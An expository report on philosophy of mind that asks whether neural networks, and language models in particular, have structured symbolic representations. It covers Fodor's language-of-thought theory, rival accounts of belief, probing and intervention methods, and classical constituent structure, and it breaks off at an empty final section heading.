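# The Representational and Computational Theories of Mind, and Whether Neural Networks Have Structured Symbolic Representations

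## Beliefs, symbols and neural networks: the basic ideas

According to the representational theory of mind, believing, wanting and fearing are relations to internal states that have meaning. A person who believes that John loves Mary, for example, has an internal state that means that John loves Mary, and believing it consists in standing in a certain relation to that state. The computational theory of mind adds that mental processes are computations. In its classical version, the core processes of thought work much as a digital computer does, by applying rules to symbols built from parts. Philosophers and cognitive scientists developed these theories mainly with human beings in mind, but the same claims now bear on artificial neural networks, especially language models, which produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Inside such a model there are only numbers, and it is not obvious whether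 any of them stand for anything, or whether they are organised in anything like the way a sentence is.

### Attitudes and representations

Ann may believe that John loves Mary, while Bill hopes that he does and Carla fears it. Philosophers call these mental states propositional attitudes, a term that goes back to Bertrand Russell. Each is directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Ann, Bill and Carla have different attitudes to the same proposition. Everyday explanations of behaviour depend on such states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a woman who walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes that there is some inside. The explanation requires both the desire and the belief.

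In this report, a representation is an internal state that is about something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Written sentences are a useful model. If someone writes "John loves Mary" on a card, the ink marks are the vehicle, the physical thing that represents. The content is what the marks represent, that John loves Mary. Only the vehicle has physical properties such as colour and length. If John does not love Mary, the card misrepresents the situation, even though the ink has no physical defect. A French sentence or a pattern of charge on a disk could be a different vehicle for the same content.

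A common mistake is to infer that a mental state is complex because its content is. Ann's belief involves John, Mary and loving, so its content is in some sense complex, but the state in her head may not have three corresponding parts. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to develop the modern theory, insisted on this point because his own claim was about the complexity of the mental state itself.

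Philosophers also distinguish types from tokens. If the card carries "John loves Mary" twice, it carries one sentence type and two tokens of it. Mental representations are types in the same way: Ann can have the same thought on Monday and on Friday, and each occasion produces a new token, which most theorists take to be an event or state in her brain. (Engineers who build language models use "token" for something else, a unit of text, as explained below.)

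Syntax is the set of rules for combining expressions, and semantics concerns what the expressions mean. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words with the same meanings, but one can be true while the other is false because the words are arranged differently. A system of representations is compositional when the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. These parts are called constituents, and not every string of words in a sentence is one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is a canonical way to break a sentence into constituents. On the usual analysis, "loves Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary", but "John loves" is not.

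Some rules of inference refer only to the syntax of sentences but still preserve truth, which is a semantic property. For example, "John loves Mary and the shop is shut" implies that John loves Mary. A clerk who knew no English could draw that conclusion by following a rule about shapes: where the mark "and" stands between two complete sentences, copy out the first. This rule would never lead the clerk from a truth to a falsehood. Logicians build whole systems of inference from rules of this kind, and a machine can follow them as well as a clerk can.

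### Rules and symbols: the Turing machine

The standard account of what such a machine does comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. His *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) describes an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol. The squares are its memory locations. At any moment the device scans one square and is in one of a finite number of internal states. It can write or erase a symbol, move one square to the left or right, and change its state. A table of rules determines what it does next, based only on its current state and the scanned symbol.

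One of Turing's own examples prints the endless sequence 010101… on alternate squares. In its shortest form the machine has a single state and three rules:

- if the scanned square is blank, print 0;
- if it holds 0, move two squares right and print 1;
- if it holds 1, move two squares right and print 0.

Starting on a blank tape, the machine prints 0, reads that 0, moves on and prints 1, and continues in this way. Under the strict definition, which allows one move at a time, Turing used four states for the same task. The rules don't specify what 0 and 1 stand for, so the machine would run the same way whether they stood for numbers, answers to a questionnaire or nothing at all.

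With a longer table, the machine could read a tape with the words JOHN, LOVES and MARY in successive locations and print a new line with the first and third words exchanged. The same rules would work for any two names because they refer to the positions of the words. On the classical computational theory, the mind also stores symbols in memory and applies mechanical rules that respond to how the symbols are arranged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the theory's defenders claim only that certain core mental processes resemble, in important respects, the computations Turing described. They do not think the brain contains a tape, and they allow a finite memory, direct access to any location, many operations at once and an element of chance.

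### Weights and activations: the neural network

A neural network has no table of rules and no central processor. It consists of nodes, each of which holds a number, its activation. Connections run between nodes, and each connection has a number too, its weight. To compute the activation of a node, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function f to the total:

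activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Suppose a node has two inputs, with weights of 0.5 and −1, and f turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Inputs of 3 and 1 give a total of 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. Inputs of 1 and 3 give a total of −2.5, so the activation is 0. Most networks arrange their nodes in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network computes at one place while processing an input.

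A network's weights are set by a training algorithm, which compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, over millions or billions of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network computes new activations for each input. When it processes "John loves Mary" and then "Mary loves John", its weights are the same both times, so any difference in how it registers who loves whom must be in the activations. Researchers looking for something like a current thought in a network therefore usually study its activation vectors, while the weights hold what the network has retained from training.

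A neural network may contain symbols. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a suitable network can carry out Turing-style computation, and engineers ordinarily run neural networks on digital computers. The same system can be described as a neural network at one level and as a symbolic computer at another, so we have to examine what a particular network does to find out whether it has symbols.

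### From text to prediction: the transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Millière and Buckner (2026) describe for philosophers in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Given the input "John loves Mary, so John bought flowers for", a program first splits the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or fragments of words. The model then replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. It also uses each token's position, because otherwise it could not tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

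At this stage the vector for "John" is the same in every text. The layers then change it, mainly through a mechanism called attention. For each token, attention computes a weighted combination of information from other tokens (in models that generate text, from earlier ones) and uses it to update that token's vector. Each token's share depends on its relevance in context. At the word "for", a large share might come from "Mary" and "loves". These shares are activations, computed anew for each input, although they are often called attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and different heads can track different relations, such as which noun a verb agrees with. Each layer also passes every vector through a small ordinary neural network.

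After the last layer, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Here "Mary" or "her" should get a high probability. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in trillions of words of text and code. They then train it on example conversations and human preferences so that it follows instructions.

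A language model's training objective shapes the model but does not describe everything the trained model does to produce its output. Some critics infer from the objective that a model merely predicts tokens and therefore cannot represent or reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. To find out whether a model that predicts "Mary" has any internal record of who loves whom, researchers have to examine what happens between input and output.

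### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers use two main methods to study a neural network's internal states. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to read a feature from activation vectors. In an intervention, they change an internal state to see what that state causes.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Someone might guess that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at a particular location, and then adds z. To probe for this, a researcher records the activation vectors at that location for many inputs and trains a classifier to recover x + y from them. If the classifier succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the location carries information about the sum.

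To intervene, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the vector at the location, which encodes 9 if the guess is right. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where the correct answer is 6, but replaces the vector at the location with the saved one. If the network uses the vector at that location as its value for x + y, it should now output 9 + 3 = 12. If the output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, the location plays the role of x + y in the network's computation.

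Suppose the network has a second location that also holds x + y perfectly, but all the connections leading out of it have a weight of zero. A probe would succeed there just as well, but swapping the vectors there would leave the network's answer at 6. Geiger and colleagues prove the general point by constructing a network with information that a probe can find but that, by design, plays no causal role.

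A probe can even succeed by computing the answer itself. A powerful classifier given the raw inputs x and y could learn to add them, and its success would show only that the classifier can add. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, but these can still mislead. Activation vectors in large models have thousands of entries, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can pick up spurious correlations among them.

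The gap also appears in networks that nobody designed to exhibit it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. Probing alone would have misled the researchers about both sets of layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes experiments that disabled features inside a model to see which ones mattered to its output. Disabling features important to both the probe and the model had a much larger effect than disabling an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

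Probes are still useful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of the information present in networks, though Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, had already identified the disconnect between probe and network as a main limitation of the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* sensibly recommends using probes to suggest where a feature might be and interventions to test whether the network uses it. Grammatical number in language models has passed both tests. Probes can detect from the activations whether a subject is singular or plural, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing that information damaged the model's ability to choose the right verb form. Interventions also need care, because a change in the output shows that a state matters but not what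 it represents.

### A short history and two questions

William of Ockham gave the idea of a mental language its first systematic treatment in his *Summa Logicae* of about 1323, but the idea faded in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he argued that the best psychology of his time already presupposed computation over mental symbols. Neural networks, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had studied in 1943, returned to prominence in the 1980s as a rival model of the mind. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that thought must be classically structured, so a network could at best implement a symbol system. The dispute had quietened by the 2000s but reopened with language models, because they handle new and complicated sentences fluently even though their designers gave them no built-in symbols for the parts of a thought.

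Whether a network's internal states represent anything is a separate question from whether those states are structured like symbols. A successful probe shows that a state carries information, and a successful intervention shows that the network uses it. But a representation must also be capable of being wrong, and something has to determine what would count as an error. If a vector does meet these conditions and represents that John loves Mary, the question about structure is whether it has constituents for John, loving and Mary that recur when the model represents that Mary loves John, and whether the model's later processing depends on them. A thermometer can be wrong about the temperature even though its reading has no subject or verb, and a network could likewise represent a great deal without containing anything like a sentence.

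## Believing as a relation to a representation in the head

A thermometer can misrepresent the temperature without believing that the room is cold. On Jerry Fodor's version of the representational theory of mind, a believer must both have a representation and stand in a particular relation to it.

### Fodor's two claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes two claims to Fodor. The first is about belief:

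X believes that p if and only if X stands in the belief relation to a representation that means that p.

Fodor makes the same claim about every other attitude, with a different relation for each. If Ann believes that John loves Mary and Bill hopes that he does, each has a representation that means that John loves Mary, but Ann stands in the belief relation to hers and Bill stands in the hope relation to his.

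The phrase "if and only if" covers two claims. The first, which critics usually attack, is that believing something requires having a representation that means it. The second is that anything that stands in the belief relation to a representation has the corresponding belief. The formula does not exclude machines, since it refers to neither neurons nor human beings.

A belief is true or false because its representation is true or false. If John does not love Mary, Ann's representation is false, and so is her belief. But the formula uses "S means that p" without explaining how a physical state comes to mean anything, so the theory needs a separate account of that.

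Fodor's second claim is that thinking is a causal sequence of representation tokens. Suppose Ann believes that John loves Mary, and that if he loves her he will buy her flowers. These two beliefs then cause her to conclude that he will buy flowers. Without this claim, Ann could have all the right representations while something else produced her conclusions. Fodor called the two claims together the representational theory of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, that name is better kept for the weaker thesis that mental representations exist. Someone could accept this thesis while holding that they occur in perception and never in thought.

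Fodor's account is compatible with Bertrand Russell's earlier analysis of attitudes as relations to propositions. A proposition is an abstract object, and Ann can be related to it indirectly, by having the belief relation to S, which expresses the proposition. Fodor accepted propositions on these terms, while Hartry Field, who also believed in mental representations, gave an account that did not use propositions.

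The representation can do things that the proposition cannot. As a physical state, it can cause Ann to act. It can also help explain how a reader can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although Twain was Clemens. On the account in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Against dispositionalism* (2017), she has two representations of the man and does not know that they stand for the same person.

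### The belief box

Philosophers often say that to believe something is to have a representation of it in one's "belief box". The phrase goes back to Stephen Schiffer (1981), and the box is a metaphor for a functional role, meaning the typical causes and effects that make a state a belief rather than a hope or a fear. Engineers can likewise make a hard drive from many materials, because what makes it a hard drive is how it interacts with the rest of the computer.

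The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists four causal connections that philosophers have often treated as characteristic of belief, and Ann's case illustrates all four. If she watches John propose to Mary, she will normally come to believe that he loves her. If she also believes that everyone who loves Mary will be at Mary's party, she will conclude that John will be there. If she wants to see John, she will intend to go. If someone asks her where he will be, she will tell them. Bill has a representation with the same content as Ann's, but he only hopes that it is true, so he does not base his plans for the evening on it.

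This list is only a sketch, and Fodor left it to psychology to discover the exact roles. Critics sometimes take the box to be a single store in which a sentence is either present or absent. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the metaphor is meant to separate the attitude from the representation, not to describe storage. One representation can then serve in several attitudes, which would explain why anyone who can believe that John loves Mary can also doubt it, hope for it or fear it.

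### Beliefs that nobody has thought of

Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, in the sense that they would agree at once if asked. But few of them have ever considered the question, and it is implausible that they had a representation of the answer all along. If they did believe it before being asked, the left-to-right half of Fodor's formula is false.

Fodor responded by restricting the formula to core cases, in which the attitude is an active cause in some mental process. The belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter is tacit until the question comes up. Once someone consciously makes that judgement and reasons from it, the theory requires a representation. Fodor's slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, reports the analogy Fodor used to defend this. People once called many liquids water,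 and chemists found that the properties they cared about belonged to H₂O. Pure samples became the core cases, and people now call the rest water only with qualifications. Fodor expected psychology to treat "belief" in the same way, so he was not trying to capture everything people ordinarily call a belief.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this concedes too much. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he imagines Cynthia, who knows there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She also seems to believe that there are at least three, that there is cheap beer in the kitchen, and so on. If her beliefs about the beer can vary in nine respects, such as brand, number and location, with ten options for each, she has a billion of them. Storing even one per cent would take ten million representations. It follows that nearly all beliefs are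 tacit, and that beliefs stored as representations, supposedly the standard case, are rare.

Some representationalists reply that a person also believes whatever she can quickly derive from what she has stored. Schwitzgebel's counterexample is the proposition that 112 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who knows the rule about adding up the digits can derive it in a moment (1 + 1 + 2 = 4), but most people did not believe it before they did the sum. Contradictions add a further problem, because everything follows from a contradiction in standard logic, so a person with two conflicting representations might believe everything.

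These are good objections to the derivability rule, but Fodor's restriction does not depend on it. He can say that Cynthia's billion beliefs are beliefs only in a loose sense and that his theory is about the few that are causally active. His theory has difficulty with those few, however, because when Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, the active representation might mean that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the door, or any of countless similar things. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls this the Problem of Causal Specification. Fodor has to hold that there is a correct answer about what the representation means, however hard it is to find, and Schwitzgebel finds that incredible.

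Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are more optimistic about discovering what a person has stored. They argue that because inference takes time, someone who has stored only "there are eight planets" should confirm that sentence faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". They add that absolute times prove little, because recalling an old password can take longer than working out something obvious for the first time. Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate the time needed for inference from the time needed to process the sentence. His doubt is reasonable in the planets case, where the second sentence is longer and includes a comparison. Experiments could control for this by giving people different information and then testing them on the same sentences. Even so, a difference in speed would only show that some information is easier to use, not that there is a sharp line between stored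 and derived beliefs.

### The queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett raised a different problem in his review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. A designer of chess programs had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

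Chandler summarises Robert Cummins's explanation of how this could happen. Suppose a program prefers to move its less valuable pieces first and also prefers aggressive moves. Early in the game, the less valuable pieces have few aggressive moves, so the program tends to bring out the more valuable ones. This can happen even if the programmer never thought about the queen. The case is harder for Fodor than the elephants on Jupiter, because the elephant belief has no effects until someone thinks of it, whereas the program's supposed belief about its queen predicts its moves in game after game.

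Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules that operate on them. A rule can be built into a system without the system representing it. Turing's machine for printing 0 and 1 follows three rules, none of which appears on its tape. Similarly, people draw logical conclusions without consulting a rule of logic. Fodor's theory requires a rule to be explicitly represented only when consulting it is one of the causes of what the system does next. The chess program represents board positions, but it never consults a rule about queens.

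The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. Whenever a belief attribution predicts a system's behaviour and nobody can find a matching representation, a defender can say that the system has a built-in rule. If "core case" just meant "case with an explicit representation", the theory would be true by definition. Defenders therefore need a way to tell, before they look for the representation, whether a system consults a piece of information.

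One clue is whether the system can use the information for more than one purpose. A human player who believes that she should get her queen out early can say so, expect the same from an opponent who shares her views, and give up the policy when a teacher tells her that it is a mistake. The program's tendency affects only its moves. If psychologists found a creature that used information in all these ways without representing it, that would be strong evidence against Fodor's theory. So the theory is testable, but behaviour alone will rarely settle whether a system represents the information. Someone has to examine the mechanism, which is fairly easy with a chess program's code and very hard with a brain.

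Fodor could instead have conceded that the program believes it should get its queen out, simply because it plays that way. But then a system could have beliefs without the matching representations, and his theory might no longer differ from those of his opponents.

### Belief as a pattern

For some of those opponents, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. If Ann believes that it is raining, she is disposed to agree when someone says so and to be surprised if the street is dry. This view, dispositionalism, was popular for much of the twentieth century. A standard objection was that it seems impossible to list the behaviour that goes with a belief without mentioning other beliefs and desires. Ann will take an umbrella, for instance, only if she wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep off the rain. Some beliefs also hardly show in behaviour. For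 example, a Muscovite in 1937 who thought that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide it.

Schwitzgebel's version avoids both difficulties by including dispositions to feel, such as the Muscovite's private disapproval, and dispositions to draw conclusions, rather than trying to reduce belief to outward behaviour. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he calls the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with a belief its "dispositional stereotype". A person believes something if she fits the stereotype well enough, much as she might fit the description of an extravert. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that these changes do not rescue dispositionalism.

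Fit comes in degrees, and Schwitzgebel's best cases depend on this. A mother says that her son does not smoke marijuana but feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. A man gradually forgets an acquaintance's name, first failing to recall it and eventually failing even to recognise it. It seems arbitrary to insist that the mother simply has the belief or lacks it, or that the man's belief vanished at a particular moment, whereas a stored sentence is either present or absent.

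Another argument for dispositionalism is a thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Belief*. An alien named Rudolfo arrives on Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like a normal human being. Even though nobody knows what is inside his head, most people would say he believes a field goal is worth three points.

The interpretivists, of whom Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, also look to patterns of behaviour, but they define belief by how an outside observer could interpret those patterns. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. An observer can use the laws of physics, as when she predicts the path of a diver through the air. She can rely on how a thing is designed to function, as when she predicts that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Or she can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, attributing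 beliefs and desires to the thing and assuming that it will act rationally on them. If a woman boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes certain phone calls, an observer can easily understand her actions by supposing that she believes a hurricane is coming, but would find no pattern in them using physics. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to show patterns of this kind. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs.

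Davidson's test is based on language. He imagines an interpreter who meets a being that speaks an unfamiliar language and tries to work out what its words mean by watching it in its surroundings. She can succeed only if she attributes beliefs and desires that make sense of what it says, and a being has beliefs if such a project could succeed in principle. Both philosophers accept that two incompatible interpretations might work equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. The great strength of interpretivism is that it fits how people attribute beliefs, which they do successfully every day without relying on knowledge of the brain.

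### The representationalist answer

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what, but they do not think this matters much, because they want a scientific account of belief. On their view, the mother has stored both the belief that her son smokes marijuana and the belief that he does not. Her mind keeps its beliefs in separate fragments, and different situations draw on different fragments. The philosopher David Lewis once noticed such an inconsistency in himself. He believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. A stored representation can also become harder to reach, which is why the man can still recognise the name he can no longer recall. These explanations answer the charge that representationalists cannot describe in-between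 cases. But the appeal to fragments needs independent evidence, since otherwise a theorist could invent a new fragment for every inconsistency.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main argument against dispositionalism is that a disposition cannot cause behavior on its own. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a person disposed to fetch a beer doesn't get off the sofa without some mental event. If the dispositionalist says that an underlying state causes the behavior, she has to say what kind of state it is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that no neural kind corresponds to a given belief, and that the obvious psychological candidate is a representation. The dispositionalist could deny that beliefs cause anything, but then she could not explain inference, in which believing some things causes a person to believe others.

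Representationalists also appeal to experiments. In a 1956 study, Jerome Bruner and his colleagues asked people to sort playing cards. Those told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. A representationalist can say that the second group represented the task in a more complicated way and had to translate each card into those terms. A dispositionalist can say that one belief about the task comes with a disposition to sort quickly and the other with a disposition to sort slowly, but this only restates the result.

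In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a deliberately dull task, turning knobs, and then asked them to tell the next participants that it was fun. They paid some people $20 for the lie and others $1. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On the usual explanation, a dollar was too little to justify lying, so the lie conflicted with their belief that they were decent, and they resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs obey laws that no commonsense stereotype includes. The result suggests that belief change has a hidden mechanism. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism consists of one representation for each belief, because a dispositionalist can also accept hidden mechanisms.

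The main disagreement between the two sides is whether the mechanism is the belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum compare dispositions with personality traits. Knowing that someone is conscientious helps predict that he will not leave dirty dishes in the sink, but his conscientiousness is not a particular thing inside him that makes him wash them. They think beliefs are particular things inside a person that cause behavior, and that if representations explain the behavior, then beliefs are relations to representations. Schwitzgebel thinks cognitive science is still too unsettled to commit to this. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he writes that he would abandon his view the day scientists found the structure that a person has if she believes her daughter is at school. So the dispute on this point is partly empirical. The causal argument is a good reason to expect that something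 inside a believer explains what she does, but it does not guarantee that her mind divides into the same units as the sentences people use to describe it.

### Maps, sentences and states without parts

David Armstrong, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, proposed that attitudes are relations to mental maps. They agreed with Fodor that believers have representations but disagreed about what these are like. Changing one thing on a map changes many others. If a cartographer moves a mountain five kilometres north, its distance from the river and its direction from the oasis change too, whereas someone with a list of sentences would have to correct each one separately. Maps also make tacit belief easier to explain, because a single map of the solar system represents that there are eight planets, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

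The same feature can be a drawback. A map with three towns on it shows which two are closest together, even if its owner has never noticed, so the view may credit people with too many beliefs. It is also hard to draw a map showing that there are some lakes east of the mountain without showing how many or where. Inconsistent beliefs like Lewis's seem to require several maps. The most serious problem is logically complex beliefs, such as the belief that if the tenor does not sing, either another singer will replace him or the theatre will cancel the concert. No map shows just that another map is wrong, or that one of two maps is right. For this reason, many cognitive scientists hold that the mind uses several formats, and Fodor himself allowed for mental images alongside mental sentences.

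Fodor's formula requires that S mean that p, but it does not specify what S is made of. Fodor did think that mental representations have sentence-like parts, but that is a further claim. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept it and note that other representationalists need not.

A representation could even have no meaningful parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Belief* describes an organism with one detector that enters state alpha when P is true (say, John loves Mary), and a separate detector that enters state beta when P and Q are both true (John loves Mary and the shop is shut). Alpha is not a part of beta, and the two have nothing important in common except what they represent. If beta causes alpha, and both states play the role of beliefs, the organism will infer P from "P and Q". It has a representation for each belief, and its thinking is a causal sequence of representations, as Fodor's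 two claims require. But beta contains no mark for "and", so the organism can't apply a general rule about that mark and would need a separate connection for every inference of this kind.

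## What it takes for a representation to have classical structure

The organism with states alpha and beta has representations, one of which causes the other, but beta has no parts that mean anything. A language of thought requires such parts. But philosophers have used "language of thought" for several claims of different strength, and someone can accept the weaker ones while rejecting the stronger.

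### Five claims under one name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these claims about mental representations and what the mind does with them:

- Compositional semantics: complex mental representations have constituents and are compositional, as sentences are.
- Logical form: some mental representations contain counterparts of words such as "and", "not", "if" and "all".
- Computation: mental processes are computations of some kind.
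- Turing-style computation: the core processes of thought are operations on symbols, broadly like those of a Turing machine.
- Syntax only: these operations depend on the form of the symbols and never on their meaning.

A map has a compositional semantics without logical form. Its symbols for a church and a river each contribute to what it represents, and so do their positions, but it has no symbol for "or". The British empiricists similarly held that simple ideas in the mind combine into complex ones, rather as the parts of a picture do, and they gave logical form no role. Perception may be another example. The visual system can combine representations of shape and size, but it is not clear that it needs one for "if".

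William of Ockham accepted logical form without computation. He analysed mental sentences with the logic of his day, six centuries before Turing described his machine. Terence Horgan and John Tienson accept compositional representations and computation, but think the computation is the kind found in neural networks. Ned Block and Michael Rescorla argue that the meaning of a symbol can affect what a Turing-style system does, so they accept Turing-style computation but reject the claim that it responds only to syntax.

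Fodor held all five claims, so evidence for one supports only part of his view. Some researchers defend the stronger claims for a narrower range of cases. C. R. Gallistel and Adam King, for example, argue for Turing-style, syntax-only computation in animal navigation but make no claim about human reasoning.

### Parts that are physically present

Fodor took the word "constituent" literally, to mean a part of a representation. In 1990, he and Brian McLaughlin stated the idea more strictly. Expression type E1 is a classical constituent of expression type E2 only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". So if Ann thinks that John loves Mary and the shop is shut, she must also have a token of the representation that means that John loves Mary, of the same type she would have if she thought only that.

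The expression "3 × 7" has the numerals "3" and "7" as classical constituents because both are parts of the expression. The numeral "21" has at most non-classical structure, because 3 and 7 can be recovered by factorising but neither numeral is part of "21".

Fodor and McLaughlin wrote that one representation is a classical constituent of another "only if" it is present whenever the other is. The organism with alpha and beta shows why this condition is not sufficient. If both its detectors work perfectly, then whenever it is in beta, which means that John loves Mary and the shop is shut, it is also in alpha, which means that John loves Mary. But alpha is still a separate state elsewhere in the organism, and a classical constituent must also be part of the whole.

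Murat Aydede thinks this definition is too narrow. He regards literal parts as one physical form of constituent structure, and he would count a system with recoverable parts as broadly classical if its operations depended on those parts. The disagreement is partly about the word "classical", but it affects which properties a neural network would need to vindicate Fodor.

### One rule for every conjunction

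Classical theorists also make a claim about processing. The clerk who copied out the first half of "John loves Mary and the shop is shut" was following a rule that logicians call conjunction elimination. On the classical view, a person who draws this inference has a token of the form S₁ & S₂ in her belief box, and a mechanical operation detaches the first part:

S₁ & S₂ → S₁

The operation that takes a thinker from "S₁ and S₂" to "S₁" works the same way whatever S₁ and S₂ mean. For example, it takes her from "whales are mammals and Paris is north of London" to "whales are mammals".

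The operation should apply only when "&" joins the two largest parts of the sentence. Suppose Ann believes that either John loves Mary and the shop is shut, or the clerk is lying. Her representation has the form (S₁ & S₂) ∨ S₃, where ∨ means "or". An operation that copied whatever stood to the left of "&" would produce S₁, which does not follow from her belief. Processing is structure-sensitive when the arrangement of the constituents determines which operation applies and what it produces, whatever those constituents are.

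Rules of this kind can replace a large number of separate connections. Suppose the organism with alpha and beta has states for 100 simple propositions and a further state for every conjunction of two of them. If order matters and a proposition can be conjoined with itself, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 conjunctions. Each has two conclusions, so the organism needs 20,000 connections. A classical system needs only two rules, one for each side of the "&", and these also cover conjunctions that are new to it. The best-known argument for classical structure, which starts from the systematicity of thought, relies on this reduction.

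A system can have constituents without processing them in a structure-sensitive way. An archive might keep sentences on cards and retrieve each card by a number on the back. The sentences have constituents, but no step in the retrieval depends on them. One of the main disputes between classical theorists and defenders of neural networks is whether a system could have structure-sensitive processing without classical constituents.

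### How rules about form could make a machine rational

People's thoughts usually follow one another in ways that make sense. Someone who believes that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale will tend to conclude that Moby Dick is a mammal. This is puzzling if the brain is a physical system, because physical causes work through properties such as shape and electric charge, and it is hard to see how such causes could make thoughts follow one another in ways that fit their meanings.

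Fodor's explanation relies on rules about form that preserve truth and that a machine can follow. If mental symbols have a physical form, and the brain's causal organisation follows such rules, then a person's thoughts will lead to one another in ways that fit their meanings, even though no part of the brain has to interpret those meanings. Fodor thought this explained how a mechanism could be rational, and many researchers considered it a decisive advance.

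Fodor's explanation works best for deduction. Rational people also judge how well evidence supports a conclusion, and the explanation extends to this only if there are suitable formal rules for such judgments too.

A more general objection is that the explanation gives meaning no causal role. Suppose Bill intends to walk to the grocery shop. Where he goes seems to depend on his intention being about the grocery shop and not the post office. But if computation depends only on form, a symbol with the same form that meant the post office would have had exactly the same effects inside his head. Meaning would be epiphenomenal, existing but causing nothing. Fodor tried to show that his theory could give meaning a causal and explanatory role, but the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that philosophers widely regard his solution as problematic.

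Block, Rescorla, Tyler Burge and others reject the claim that computation depends only on syntax. They hold a semantic view of computation, on which what a symbol means can influence what happens to it. For example, the mental symbol for "and" expresses a truth table on which the whole is true if and only if both parts are. According to the semantic view, this is one reason why the mind infers S₁ from S₁ & S₂, and the computation would have gone differently if the symbol had meant "or". The meaning can have this effect without an interpreter in the head consulting the truth table, just as a baseball's momentum can help break a window that doesn't represent the momentum.

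The example is less decisive than it looks, because a symbol that meant "or" would normally have had a different role in the computation too, and a defender of the syntax-only claim can say that this role has the effects, rather than the meaning. The dispute is partly about what makes two tokens the same symbol. Most current theorists hold that a mental word for cats could have meant something else, just as the English word "cat" could. Rescorla argues that at least some mental symbols have their meanings essentially, so a state with the same form and a different meaning would be a different symbol. His view makes it easier to give meaning a causal role. But those who reject the syntax-only claim lose Fodor's explanation of why thoughts make sense together, and they have so far done little to replace it.

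Both sides agree that one operation applies to every conjunction and that it doesn't depend on what S₁ and S₂ mean. An experimenter can therefore test a network for structure-sensitive processing without first deciding whether the meaning of "and" has effects of its own.

### Six properties and the evidence for them

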